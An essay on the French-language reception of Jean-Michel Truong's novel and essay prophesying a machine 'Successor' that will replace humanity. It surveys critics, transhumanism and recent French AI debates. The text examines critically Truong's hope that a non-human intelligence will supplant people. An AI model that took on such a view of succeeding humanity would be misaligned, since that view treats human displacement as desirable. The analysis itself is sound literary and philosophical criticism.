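# The French-language reception of Jean-Michel Truong's "Totalement inhumaine" and its prophecy of a Successor to humanity

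## Truong's books and the argument for a Successor

Jean-Michel Truong (born 1950) is a French novelist and essayist who holds that an intelligence of machines and software, which he calls the Successor (*le Successeur*), will take humanity's place. He first built a novel around the idea, *Le Successeur de pierre* (1999), and then defended it in an essay, *Totalement inhumaine* (2001). LibraryThing's member-compiled profile, *Jean-Michel Truong*, lists him as a writer and lecturer who studied at two universities in Strasbourg.

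The Paris publisher Denoël published *Le Successeur de pierre* in April 1999 as a 542-page paperback, according to Author Wars' bibliographic entry for the book. The novel won the Grand Prix de l'Imaginaire, a French award for science fiction and fantasy, according to the database BDFI. Les Empêcheurs de penser en rond, a small publisher of philosophy and social science, later published *Totalement inhumaine*.

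Two other novels by Truong imagine societies that manage people as stock, though neither is about the Successor. *Reproduction interdite*, about an industry that raises human clones, was on sale in paperback by September 1990, according to Author Wars' *Reproduction interdite*. *Eternity Express*, which puts ageing Europeans on a train to a retirement city in China, came out with Albin Michel in 2003, according to Author Wars' *Eternity express*. The essay's argument also relies partly on the low estimate of human conduct found in these novels.

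*Le Successeur de pierre* takes place in the 2030s. After a plague, the authorities have shut most people into individual cells for life, where they work, talk and make friends only through a computer network. Calvin, a young man who has known no other life, begins an investigation that leads to a secret of the Catholic Church. The title is a pun on *successeur de Pierre*, a traditional name for the pope as the successor of Saint Peter. Without the capital letter, *pierre* means stone, which suggests the mineral matter of computer chips.

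### The argument, step by step

The essay makes the case directly instead of through a plot. The summary below paraphrases its general thesis and does not follow its wording or chapter order.

Truong starts from the premise that the human body carries intelligence and consciousness now, but something else could carry them later. The rest of his argument depends on this philosophical claim. A reader who thinks consciousness needs a living body can accept everything Truong says about computers and still deny that they could inherit anything from us.

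In Truong's account, the new carrier consists of networked computers and the programs that run on them. It resembles an ecosystem in which the software inhabits the hardware. It is not a robot, and no laboratory builds it on purpose.

Those inhabitants evolve through what Truong calls "e-genes", pieces of software that play the part genes play in living things. Programmers copy, alter and combine code, and users keep some programs and abandon others. Programmers then build on the versions that survive. This process has the copying, variation and selection that Darwinian evolution requires, and it needs no designer with an overall plan.

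Much of this was a fair description of the software business in 2001. But Truong also predicts that the process will produce an intelligence with a course of its own, and the analogy does not easily support that. As long as people do the selecting, selection favours programs that people find useful, much as breeders get the dogs they want. For a Successor to emerge, the programs that spread best must at some point stop being the ones that serve their users. That could happen, for instance, if software came to choose and copy other software, or if people grew too dependent on a system to drop it when it harmed them. But this is a further assumption, which does not follow from copying and variation alone.

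In Truong's argument, humans play a large and mostly unwitting part in bringing about the Successor. They finance the networks, write the programs and keep the machines running. An investor looking for a return and an office worker installing the latest software both contribute for ordinary reasons, and nobody has to want a Successor. As an account of motives, this is the most plausible part of the argument because it requires no conspiracy or fanatics.

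Truong also claims that people could not prevent the outcome. This makes the essay a work of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and that human choices cannot change its course. But his argument about everyday motives supports only the weaker conclusion that the process does not stop by itself. Even if no single company or country could halt the growth of the network by dropping out, since others would carry on, all of them together might still halt or steer it by treaty or law. The outcome is inevitable only if collective restraint fails every time, and that is a claim about politics more than about technology.

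Truong forecasts that the Successor will outlast humanity because it will not have a living body. An intelligence of this kind would not need air, food, a narrow range of temperatures or a planet that supplies them, so it could in principle continue where humans had died out. But a network that relies on people for electricity and spare parts would fail without them, so the Successor can outlast humanity only if it first learns to maintain itself.

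Last, there is a judgement of value. Truong does not treat the replacement of humanity as simply a catastrophe. Looking back on the atrocities of the twentieth century, he doubts that humans deserve to be the last word in intelligence. The essay's title lends itself to the point, since *inhumain* in French, like "inhuman" in English, can mean either cruel or merely not human. The cruelty so far has been the work of humans, and an intelligence that owed nothing to our nature might be free of it. (It might equally have no kindness. Being non-human settles neither question.)

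This verdict is independent of the forecast. Someone could expect the Successor but dread it, or share Truong's opinion of humanity but find the scenario fanciful.

### What the novel does differently

The novel shows through a story the dependence on machines that the essay has to assert. Its characters cannot touch one another, and their entire social life takes place on the network. In such a world, it seems a short step from using a system to serving it, without Truong having to prove it.

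But in the novel, a plague drives people into their cells, and the emergency explains why they accept an arrangement that would otherwise be intolerable. The essay has no such disaster, so commerce and convenience have to produce the same kind of dependence slowly and without compulsion. A novelist can also decide that resistance comes too late. So the novel can make the outcome vivid, and perhaps make it feel inevitable, without adding any evidence that it is.

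### The Successor and the enhanced human

French writers often discuss the replacement of humanity under the heading of transhumanism, the movement that wants to use technology to extend human abilities and lifespan. *L'avenir du transhumanisme* (2020), published by the Paris think tank Institut Diderot, describes the movement as both intellectual and practical. Transhumanists believe that new technologies can fundamentally improve the human condition and that doing so is highly desirable. They also study and promote these technologies, partly by trying to influence public policy and research funding.

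The posthuman is what comes after the human, whether people are altered or replaced. In *L’avenir du posthumanisme ou les limites de l’humain*, a lecture published by the same institute, the philosopher Jean-Michel Besnier (2023) discusses two meanings of posthumanism. The first is the prospect of a world in which humans no longer have a place, and the second is a system of values meant to replace humanism. Besnier encountered the word in the second sense in 1999, the year of Truong's novel, when the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk argued in a much-disputed lecture that a humanism founded on books had come to an end in a digital age.

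The Successor is an extreme case of the first meaning. In the foreword to the lecture, the philosopher André Comte-Sponville describes posthumanism as something like the last stage of transhumanism, when people have been improved for so long that the result is another species, or even something other than life, that would replace us. Truong's Successor is also something other than a living species in the usual sense, but humans don't turn into it. It develops beside humanity, in the network, while the people who feed it remain as they were.

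Transhumanism and Truong's scenario differ most over death. Besnier's list of transhumanist remedies includes mind uploading, the transfer of a brain's contents to silicon chips or into cyberspace. Uploading and the Successor both end with intelligence in silicon, but a person who uploads hopes to survive with memories and character intact, while the Successor preserves nobody. The only benefit Truong's scenario could offer people is comfort in the thought that some intelligence will survive.

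The line is less clear at the radical end of the movement. Besnier argues that the transhumanist programme as a whole already amounts to the end of the human, because without birth, suffering, illness, ageing and death, little is left that we would recognise. Some radicals say openly that they want to make a non-human type, while others wait for a self-aware artificial intelligence as believers wait for salvation. Besnier therefore refuses to count transhumanists among the heirs of the Enlightenment, since progress implies continuity and they are asking for a break. Truong also expects a break, but these radicals want to bring it about, whereas in his account it arrives whether anyone wants it or not.

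Besnier also distinguishes two reasons people give for wanting human dominance to end. Some, among whom he counts most transhumanists, consider humans feeble and bound to be overtaken by the technology they invented. Others consider humans harmful, a view he attributes to many ecologists. Truong draws on both. In his forecast, humans are a carrier that a better one will overtake, and he condemns them for the harm they have done. The combination is unusual because people who condemn humanity for its destructiveness do not generally look to computer networks for something better.

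The word also has a third use. In *Qui était l'humain?*, Herbrechter (2025) warns against confusing posthumanism with the transhumanist wish to make people immortal or nearly so. Herbrechter's "critical posthumanism" continues the questioning of humanism by French philosophers such as Michel Foucault and Jacques Derrida. It is a way of rethinking what "human" means, and a person can practise it without expecting any machine to take over. Truong makes a prediction about what will exist, so a critic who reads the Successor only as a metaphor for our changing idea of ourselves does not address the essay's main claim.

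Truong is not the only writer to present the future as settled. Besnier cites Laurent Alexandre, a French essayist with whom he wrote a book on transhumanism in 2016. Alexandre says we can either board the train of artificial intelligence or stay on the platform as the "chimpanzees of the future". He treats the technology as inevitable, but he leaves people a choice and urges them to hurry. In Truong's version, the people who embrace the technology and help it along are building the Successor, which will replace them along with everyone else.

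## Reviews, interviews and objections, 1999 to 2014

Truong's forecast first won recognition as fiction. His novel *Le Successeur de pierre* won the Grand Prix de l'Imaginaire for French-language novels, according to Author Wars, which gives no year for the prize. The award shows that the jury thought highly of the novel, but jurors could admire it without believing in the Successor.

Lambert (2009) notes in *La version française de l'imaginaire posthumain* that Truong's clone novel, *Reproduction interdite*, first appeared in 1989 and was reissued in 1999. So a publisher saw a market for the older book the same year Denoël brought out the new one.

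Lambert's survey of French posthuman fiction is the only substantial critical discussion of Truong found from these years. Press reviews, interviews and broadcasts may well survive in French, Belgian, Swiss or Quebec archives, as may notices in the science-fiction magazines *Bifrost* and *Galaxies*. It is unclear whether the essayists David Le Breton, Jean-Claude Guillebaud and Jean-Michel Besnier discussed *Totalement inhumaine* in their own books. No reply by Truong to a critic has been found, so the only answers to the objections below come from his own text.

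### Lambert's survey

Hervé-Pierre Lambert worked at Kyushu University in Japan and published the survey there in December 2009, eight years after Truong's essay. He treats the posthuman as a theme that arose in North America, where writers and artists imagined humans using biotechnology, artificial intelligence and nanotechnology to produce the species that would replace them. He examines how the French took up this theme and finds that, on the whole, they presented it as a catastrophe.

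Lambert names five novelists in this current: Truong, Maurice G. Dantec, Michel Houellebecq, Pierre Bordage and Serge Lehman. He says in a note that the list is incomplete and that he chose works by the importance people currently grant them. So ten years after the novel, at least one scholar still counted Truong among the important writers. Lambert also identifies him as the only scientist in the group, a specialist in artificial intelligence. That background makes what Truong writes about software and networks more credible, but it gives him no special authority on whether humanity deserves to last.

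However, Lambert gives Truong little space. Dantec has a whole section of the survey, while Truong appears in four short passages over twenty pages, and the Successor takes up one paragraph. This is partly because Lambert's French novelists mostly write about cloning and altered bodies, so a replacement for humanity made of programs and machines is marginal to his subject.

Lambert introduces the Successor through the Singularity, an idea he credits to the American writer Vernor Vinge and traces forward to the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The Singularity is the moment when machines commanded by artificial intelligence become powerful enough to overtake and succeed humans. Lambert writes that Truong makes himself the "sombre prophète" (dark prophet) of this moment, "qu'il appelle le « Successeur »", and gives a fictional version of it in the novel. Lambert describes the end of the essay as "un grand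 moment de pessimisme anti-humaniste", in which humanity disintegrates and a cosmic apocalypse follows.

Treating the Successor as another name for the Singularity obscures the difference between a form of life and a moment. Lambert himself quotes Truong's definition of the Successor as a new form of life "susceptible de prendre la suite de l'homme" (capable of taking over from man) as the dwelling place of consciousness. According to Lambert, supporters of the Singularity expected it within about fifty years, a forecast that can be tested by waiting. Truong's definition gives no date, so a critic who thought the fifty-year timetable absurd would still have to address the possibility of a slow handover that nobody could date to a particular year.

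Lambert also describes the prophecy as the coming domination of artificial intelligence over the human species. This reading has some basis, since in Truong's account people already work for the network without meaning to. But Truong defines the Successor as what will carry consciousness after us, which could happen without machines ever ruling humans.

The survey cites only three pages of the essay, one for the definition and two for the ending. Lambert does not discuss the "e-genes" or the claim that software evolves, so he never argues that the succession couldn't happen. His subject largely explains these omissions. He holds that in France the posthuman belonged essentially to literature and the visual arts, and that French universities had no equivalent of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where philosophers treated such futures as real possibilities. He therefore reads the essay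 alongside novels and responds to its mood. Truong had invited this reading by telling the same story as fiction two years earlier, but it neither supports nor refutes the essay's factual claims.

Lambert could have raised a deeper objection. Early in the survey he reports the French philosopher Paul Ricœur's distinction between literary and technological fictions, which he takes from the American philosopher Don Ihde. For Ricœur, literary fictions keep the human body as it actually exists, while technological fictions give up that constraint. Lambert concludes that posthuman fiction is technological in this sense. Truong gives up the same constraint, since his premise is that consciousness can move out of the human body.

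Lambert does not raise this with Truong, and it would not have settled the matter. Novels and tragedies have always assumed a human body. We can learn a good deal from that about both genres, and perhaps about how we understand our own lives, but it doesn't show that a mind needs such a body.

### The charge of pessimism

Lambert thinks the French writers inherited their gloom from the nineteenth-century Catholic polemicists who denounced progress, and from a long-standing disgust with modern life presented as a moral position. He also points to a more recent French anxiety about national decline. He calls this cultural pessimism "génétiquement programmé" and says it found a new motif in the Singularity. He introduces Truong at this point in his argument.

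The explanation fits Dantec, who claimed the Catholic pamphleteer Léon Bloy as a master and wrote that France had left history for good. It also fits Houellebecq, whose comedian in *La possibilité d'une île* makes a career of mocking the middle classes. But nearly all of Lambert's evidence comes from these two writers. He quotes Truong only on humanity as a whole, never on France or its decline. And even if Lambert is right about where the mood came from, that does not settle whether it is justified.

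A likelier source for Truong's pessimism appears a few pages later in the same survey. Lambert reports that in *Reproduction interdite* Truong explicitly compares a factory for human clones in Alsace to the concentration camps, and that the story ends with the systematic slaughter of all the clones. Truong comes from Alsace. Author Wars gives his birthplace as Wasselonne, in the Bas-Rhin, the department where the Nazis ran the Natzweiler-Struthof concentration camp. None of this has much to do with Bloy. The novel's horror is administrative and entirely human, and it is modelled on things people had done within living memory.

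The passage that Lambert quotes from the essay's last pages shows fairly clearly that Truong is pessimistic about humanity. Truong compares the coming shock to a high-energy collision of particles. Just as the collision reveals the final truths of matter, the shock and the "abominations" that follow it will expose the ultimate nature of "la matière humaine". They will also justify, by contrast, "l'immense espérance" that Truong places in the Successor.

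Lambert presents this sentence as the climax of the essay's pessimism. He is right about Truong's view of people, but the sentence ends in hope. Truong expects the worst of humans and something much better from what follows them, so "dark prophet" describes only half of his position. Unlike most pessimists about technology, who fear that machines will ruin a humanity worth keeping, Truong has a low opinion of humanity itself.

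Lambert's opening pages describe this mixture better. He cites the historian of science Dominique Lecourt, who divided thinkers about the posthuman into catastrophists and prophets of technology, and argued in 2003 that both drew on the same religious source, which gives technology a mission of salvation. Lambert places the prophets in the United States and the catastrophists in Europe. He does not assign Truong to either camp, but Truong would belong to both. Truong's ending follows the pattern of an apocalypse, with a time of abominations and then a redeemer, except that the redeemer does not come to save anyone.

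Lambert uses the word "pessimism" only as a description and offers no evidence that people are better than Truong thinks. As a criticism, the word would mean that Truong's view is darker than the evidence warrants, which can be tested on the passage Lambert quotes.

The argument there depends heavily on the comparison with particles, which is weak. Physicists smash particles together to learn about matter everywhere, on the assumption that the same laws hold inside and outside the collision. People's conduct, however, changes with their circumstances, so what they do while a society falls apart shows only how they behave in those conditions. Truong gives no reason to think this reveals their ultimate nature any more than what they do on an ordinary working day.

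The abominations in the passage have not happened yet, so Truong is also using his own prediction that people will behave terribly to support his hope for the Successor. He can cite real atrocities too, and a critic who simply called him gloomy would still have to address those. But the same history includes people who risked their lives to hide strangers, and a judgement of human nature has to include them. Critics can therefore fairly call him pessimistic for judging human nature as a whole by its worst conduct, but not for insisting that this conduct was real and could return.

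Lambert's other criticism involving Truong is harsher. He writes that French posthuman fiction is obsessed with conflicts between civilisations provoked by a conquering Islam, as though the novelists were dramatising the theses of the American political scientist Samuel Huntington. His examples include *Le Successeur de pierre*, Houellebecq's *La possibilité d'une île* and Dantec's *Cosmos incorporated*. He attributes such plots, which are pessimistic about one part of humanity rather than all of it, to national fantasies.

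Lambert cites no scene from Truong's novel to support this. His fuller examples come from Dantec, Houellebecq and Bordage. But he refers to his separate article on war in French-language posthuman fiction, where he may make the case at greater length.

### The charge of determinism

Lambert does not accuse Truong of technological determinism. He comes closest with the words "prophet" and "prophecy", which suggest an event that will happen whatever anyone does. Determinism is an obvious charge against a book that presents the succession as unstoppable, and readers can use the passages in the survey to judge whether it is fair.

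Truong's definition is cautious, because the French word *susceptible* means capable of something or liable to it, and a thing capable of taking over from humans might never do so. On the last pages, however, he writes in the plain future tense about what the shock will expose and justify. His argument therefore has to get from a possibility to a certainty, and in neither passage does he give a reason for ruling out collective restraint.

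Expecting something is also different from thinking that nobody could prevent it. A doctor may fully expect a patient to go on smoking and fall ill, while knowing that the patient could stop tomorrow. A reader could accept the Successor as a forecast of that kind, based on how people usually behave, but Truong claims more than that.

A prophet need not be a determinist. In the Bible, Jonah announces that Nineveh will fall in forty days, but the city repents and survives. The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy gave the idea a modern form in *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002), which Lambert mentions among the French criticisms of posthuman ideology. Dupuy proposed that people treat a future catastrophe as their fate so that they will find the will to avert it.

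The ending of *Totalement inhumaine* makes it hard to sustain the charitable reading of the book as a warning in the form of a prediction. Truong says there that the disaster will vindicate an immense hope. Someone who wants to frighten readers into action does not usually tell them this, because it gives them a reason to ignore the warning.

Lambert's account of Dantec shows that this hope is separate from a belief in inevitability. Dantec also thought that a transformation of humanity was inescapable and already under way, but he drew the opposite practical conclusion. He called for resistance, new freedoms and a new metaphysics, so that people would be equal to the change. He named his goal the "metahuman" to distinguish it from the posthuman. For Lambert, the posthuman is something to undergo, while the metahuman is something to invent. On this view, people cannot prevent the change but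 can influence what it produces.

Lambert closes the survey with a line from Houellebecq's *La possibilité d'une île* in which the speaker watches the disappearance of the species "sans regret". The line expresses neither resistance nor hope. All three writers expect humanity as we know it to end, and Lambert finds them all catastrophic in outlook. But one wants to fight for the outcome, Houellebecq (or at least his character) no longer cares, and Truong looks forward to what comes next.

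### The 2012 reissue

Gallimard reissued the novel in 2012 as number 428 in its paperback series Folio Science-fiction, according to the French defence ministry's library catalogue. The book had 638 pages and cost €9.10. Author Wars lists the price of Denoël's 1999 edition as 129 francs, a little under €20. The new edition had almost a hundred more pages than the first, probably because it was physically smaller.

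The Folio reissue suggests that Gallimard expected *Le Successeur de pierre* to find readers thirteen years after it first appeared, but it is weak evidence for anything more. Lambert had cited the novel in 2009 as part of the Pocket paperback series, so the Folio edition may only have replaced an earlier paperback. Denoël also belongs to the Gallimard group, which would have made the novel an easy choice for the series.

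The catalogue entry covers only the novel and contains no sales figures. A reader in 2012 could buy the novel for the sealed cells and the secret of the Church, enjoy it as a thriller, and never learn that Truong had later defended its central idea as a prediction.

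## Academic readings and the French AI debate, 2015 to 2026

The only sustained discussion of Truong known from these years is an eleven-page article by Tony Thorström of Uppsala University in Sweden, which discusses the novel *Le Successeur de pierre* but not the essay's forecast. It appeared in *Faire corps* (2017), number 38 of the journal *Iris*. The journal belongs to a research centre in Grenoble that studies *l'imaginaire*, roughly the stock of images and stories through which people understand the world.

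The article appeared in a special section on the contemporary body as a question of identity, which Marianne Cloutier and Alexandre Klein edited from two universities in Quebec. The section also includes a piece on hybrid bodies in two novels by the Algerian writer Malika Mokeddem. Truong's novel of sealed cells suits the section's theme well, but the contributors had no particular reason to ask whether a machine intelligence would really displace humanity.

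Thorström also came to Truong from literature. Thorström's 2015 thesis, *Aux frontières de l'anthropocentrisme* (listed in the Swedish dissertation database Avhandlingar.se), examined the border between humans and animals in Houellebecq's novels. The article moves on to the border between humans and machines.

### The "ontology of emergence"

Thorström argues that Truong's novel invites readers to exchange one ontology, or account of what kinds of things exist, for another. The old ontology is anthropocentric, placing humans at the centre, and dualist, treating mind and body as separate. Thorström sees the new one as an "ontology of emergence", in which bodies and identities take shape through the connections between people, machines and their surroundings rather than existing from the start. Agency, the power to act, takes shape in the same way, which is why the article's title refers to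 its "redistribution".

(Read literally, the French abstract has this backwards. *Substituer A à B* means to put A in the place of B, and the abstract has the human-centred view taking the place of the ontology of emergence. The English version and the article's title make the intended direction clear.)

Thorström relies on three theorists for the idea that a human being has multiple "virtualités", or potentialities. Their own books make it fairly easy to infer how each one's ideas would apply to Truong's cells.

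Félix Guattari, a French psychoanalyst and co-author with the philosopher Gilles Deleuze, held that families, institutions, media and machines all help to produce a person's sense of self. In *Chaosmose* (1992) he added that technical machines count as self-maintaining systems when considered together with the people who build and run them. On this account, the network helped make Truong's hero Calvin who he is, and is not just a tool he uses.

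The American media theorist Mark B. N. Hansen gives the body more importance, arguing that digital data has no form of its own and becomes an image or an experience only when a living body gives it form. Truong's prisoners still have bodies and must see, hear and feel whatever reaches them through the network.

Brian Rotman, a mathematician turned cultural theorist, argued in *Becoming Beside Ourselves* (2008) that alphabetic writing encouraged the idea of a mind without a body. Letters record words but leave out tone of voice and gesture, so readers grew used to an "I" that speaks from nowhere. Rotman thought networked computing was producing a different kind of self, spread over many places at once.

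These theories support the idea of the Successor less than Thorström's use of them might suggest. Guattari's self-maintaining systems resemble Truong's ecosystem of software and hardware, but they include people. Hansen's and Rotman's theories are harder to reconcile with the forecast. If data needs a living body to become experience, as Hansen argues, a network that outlived every body would experience nothing. For Rotman, the bodiless mind is largely an illusion produced by alphabetic writing, so Truong's premise that consciousness can leave the body may be a late example of it.

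That premise also makes it difficult to extend Thorström's reading from the novel to the essay. A consciousness that can change carriers sounds like a modern form of dualism. Truong could reply that nothing has to move, since consciousness might arise again wherever matter is organised in the right way. This reply fits an ontology of emergence, but it would make the Successor's consciousness a new one rather than a continuation of ours. The Successor would then succeed us only in the sense that mammals succeeded the dinosaurs.

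The novel gives some grounds for resisting Thorström's reading. "Potentialities" is a strangely hopeful word for people whom the authorities have locked up for life. The network may well shape who the prisoners become, but their confinement is an old form of human agency, in which officials give orders and others suffer the consequences.

### A reading and a forecast

Thorström's thesis and Truong's prophecy require different evidence. A reader can check the thesis against the novel by asking whether its characters and machines form one another as Thorström describes. Developments in computing since 1999 can neither confirm nor refute the thesis. The prophecy depends on whether software will ever maintain itself and spread without serving its users. A reader's judgment of the article therefore need not affect whether they expect a Successor.

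The two overlap on the question of whether humanity could prevent the succession. If the power to act is spread across people and machines, it is less clear who would prevent it, because the network has already shaped what those people want. This gives Truong's belief in inevitability some support that the essay's account of everyday motives does not. The support is limited, because we can know where agency comes from without knowing how much of it legislatures and companies still have. Drinkers' habits also shape what they want, yet governments have managed to tax and restrict alcohol.

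### Truong's name after 2015

Truong's latest dated publication in the record predates Thorström's article. It is a revised edition of *Reproduction interdite*, a 562-page paperback that Gallimard issued in April 2015, according to Author Wars. The novel was then twenty-six years old, and the revision suggests that Truong himself went back to the text. But the novel is about clones, so the new edition doesn't indicate what he thought about computers at the time.

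Truong is not known to have commented on ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, and no known article, thesis, podcast or blog post tests *Totalement inhumaine* against the AI systems of the 2020s. Interviews are especially easy to miss, since local radio stations and small festivals often leave no searchable transcript.

In the autumn of 2026, the novelist Thélyson Orélien was accused of using AI to write *C'était ça ou mourir*, a contender for the Prix Goncourt. The technology site Numerama responded with a guide to five novels about artificial intelligence, *Voici les meilleurs romans de science-fiction sur l'intelligence artificielle à lire* (Fabris, 2026). It includes books by Clifford Simak, Kazuo Ishiguro and others, but none by Truong, a small sign of who comes to mind in France when the subject is fiction about AI.

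A list of five leaves out nearly everything, so the omission is weak evidence about Truong's reputation. The list does include Simak's *Demain les chiens*, an American novel of 1952 about a succession. Most humans abandon the Earth for another form of life on Jupiter, and intelligent dogs inherit the planet with robots to serve as their hands. In Ishiguro's *Klara et le Soleil*, also on the list, a mother hopes that a machine can replace her dying daughter. Fabris therefore included the theme of replacement, but with newcomers that are gentler, or at least more familiar, than the one Truong imagined.

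### Replacement by machines in the recent debate

French-speaking philosophers and essayists have continued to argue about whether humanity is preparing its own replacement. Some of their positions resemble Truong's, but there is no evidence that any of them had him in mind. The comparisons below are meant only to help locate his position.

The wording closest to Truong's is in the foreword to Besnier's 2023 lecture, which raises the question of whether we are contributing to our own disappearance by preparing "une nouvelle espèce qui prendrait la relève de la nôtre" (a new species that would take over from ours). Truong had defined the Successor in 2001 as a form of life capable of taking over from man. The foreword's notes refer to Nietzsche, whose Zarathustra teaches that man is something to be overcome.

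The foreword then raises the question of a "humanisme de substitution", a substitute humanism with its own system of values. Truong instead bases his hope on what the Successor would lack, so anyone who wants to share that hope has to answer the foreword's question first.

The anthropologist and economist Paul Jorion goes further than Truong in thinking that the decisive moment has passed. In *L'Avènement de la Singularité* (2024), he argues that technological growth has already become uncontrollable and irreversible, and that AI has been more intelligent than humans since GPT-4 arrived on 14 March 2023. If he is right, the European Parliament acted too late when it adopted the AI Act, its law regulating the technology, on 13 March 2024.

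The AI Act is a poor test of Truong's own claim that the succession is inevitable, though, because it is meant to regulate AI, not stop it.

Jorion's date also helps to separate the Singularity from the Successor, which Lambert had treated as the same thing. Even if machines did overtake human intelligence in March 2023, people went on supplying them with electricity and chips, and the machines did not replace humanity. Replacement might come centuries after overtaking, or never, so a reader can accept everything Jorion says about GPT-4 without accepting Truong's forecast.

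A 2025 essay in the online magazine La Vie des idées rejects the terms of this debate. It cites the 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation concerned with the dangers of AI, called for a pause in large AI experiments and asked whether we should develop nonhuman minds that might eventually replace us. The essay replies that we are facing a new industrial revolution, which automates mental activities as earlier ones automated manual work, rather than the arrival of an algorithmic consciousness or a digital mind.

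The essay refers to the French philosophers Gilbert Simondon, who wrote in 1958 that the reality in machines is human, made up of human gestures fixed in structures that function, and Georges Canguilhem, who argued in 1980 against treating the brain as a computer. If Simondon is right, a program that writes prose is closer to a loom than to a rival author, since the program and the loom both run on stored human work.

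Truong could accept much of this, since the investors and office workers in his argument are automating things too. He disagrees with La Vie des idées about where the process ends. He needs the Successor to be conscious, because it is supposed to carry on consciousness after us. Automation alone could at most lead to a world in which machines did all the work and people no longer mattered to it. Machines would then have replaced humanity in function, but nobody would be there to experience it, and Truong's "immense espérance" would have no object.

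The objection from automation is also limited, because it concerns what we face in 2025. It does not rule out a digital mind in 2125, and Truong set no date. To refute him, a critic would need the stronger claim that no amount of automation could ever produce consciousness. Canguilhem's arguments point toward that claim, but they are as open to dispute as Truong's opposite premise.

La Grande Conversation's *Aux miroirs de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), a discussion between the philosopher Anne Alombert and Henri Verdier, raises a different difficulty. Verdier observes that learning to read connects the brain's areas for vision and hearing, so a technique can alter us biologically. He suggests to Alombert that the new technologies also put a definition of the human at stake. The discussion also questions the assumption, implicit in the phrase "artificial intelligence", that human and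 machine intelligence are separate.

Truong's forecast depends on that picture of two intelligences, since one has to take over from the other. If human thinking has been partly technical since people learned to write, there may be no clear point at which a handover could occur. Thorström found a similar argument in *Le Successeur de pierre* nine years earlier, with Rotman's alphabet in the role that Verdier gives to reading. On Thorström's reading, the novel therefore supplies an argument against the way *Totalement inhumaine* describes the future.

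The argument is not decisive. Two things can differ even when the boundary between them is blurred, as day and night do, and a network that kept running with no people left would plainly be something other than a human with tools. Truong and the speakers in La Grande Conversation also share a more immediate worry, that people come to depend on a technology until they can no longer do without it. Truong treats this dependence as a step towards the Successor. The speakers worry about it for the sake of the people concerned, and one can try to reduce it without taking any view on what might come after them.
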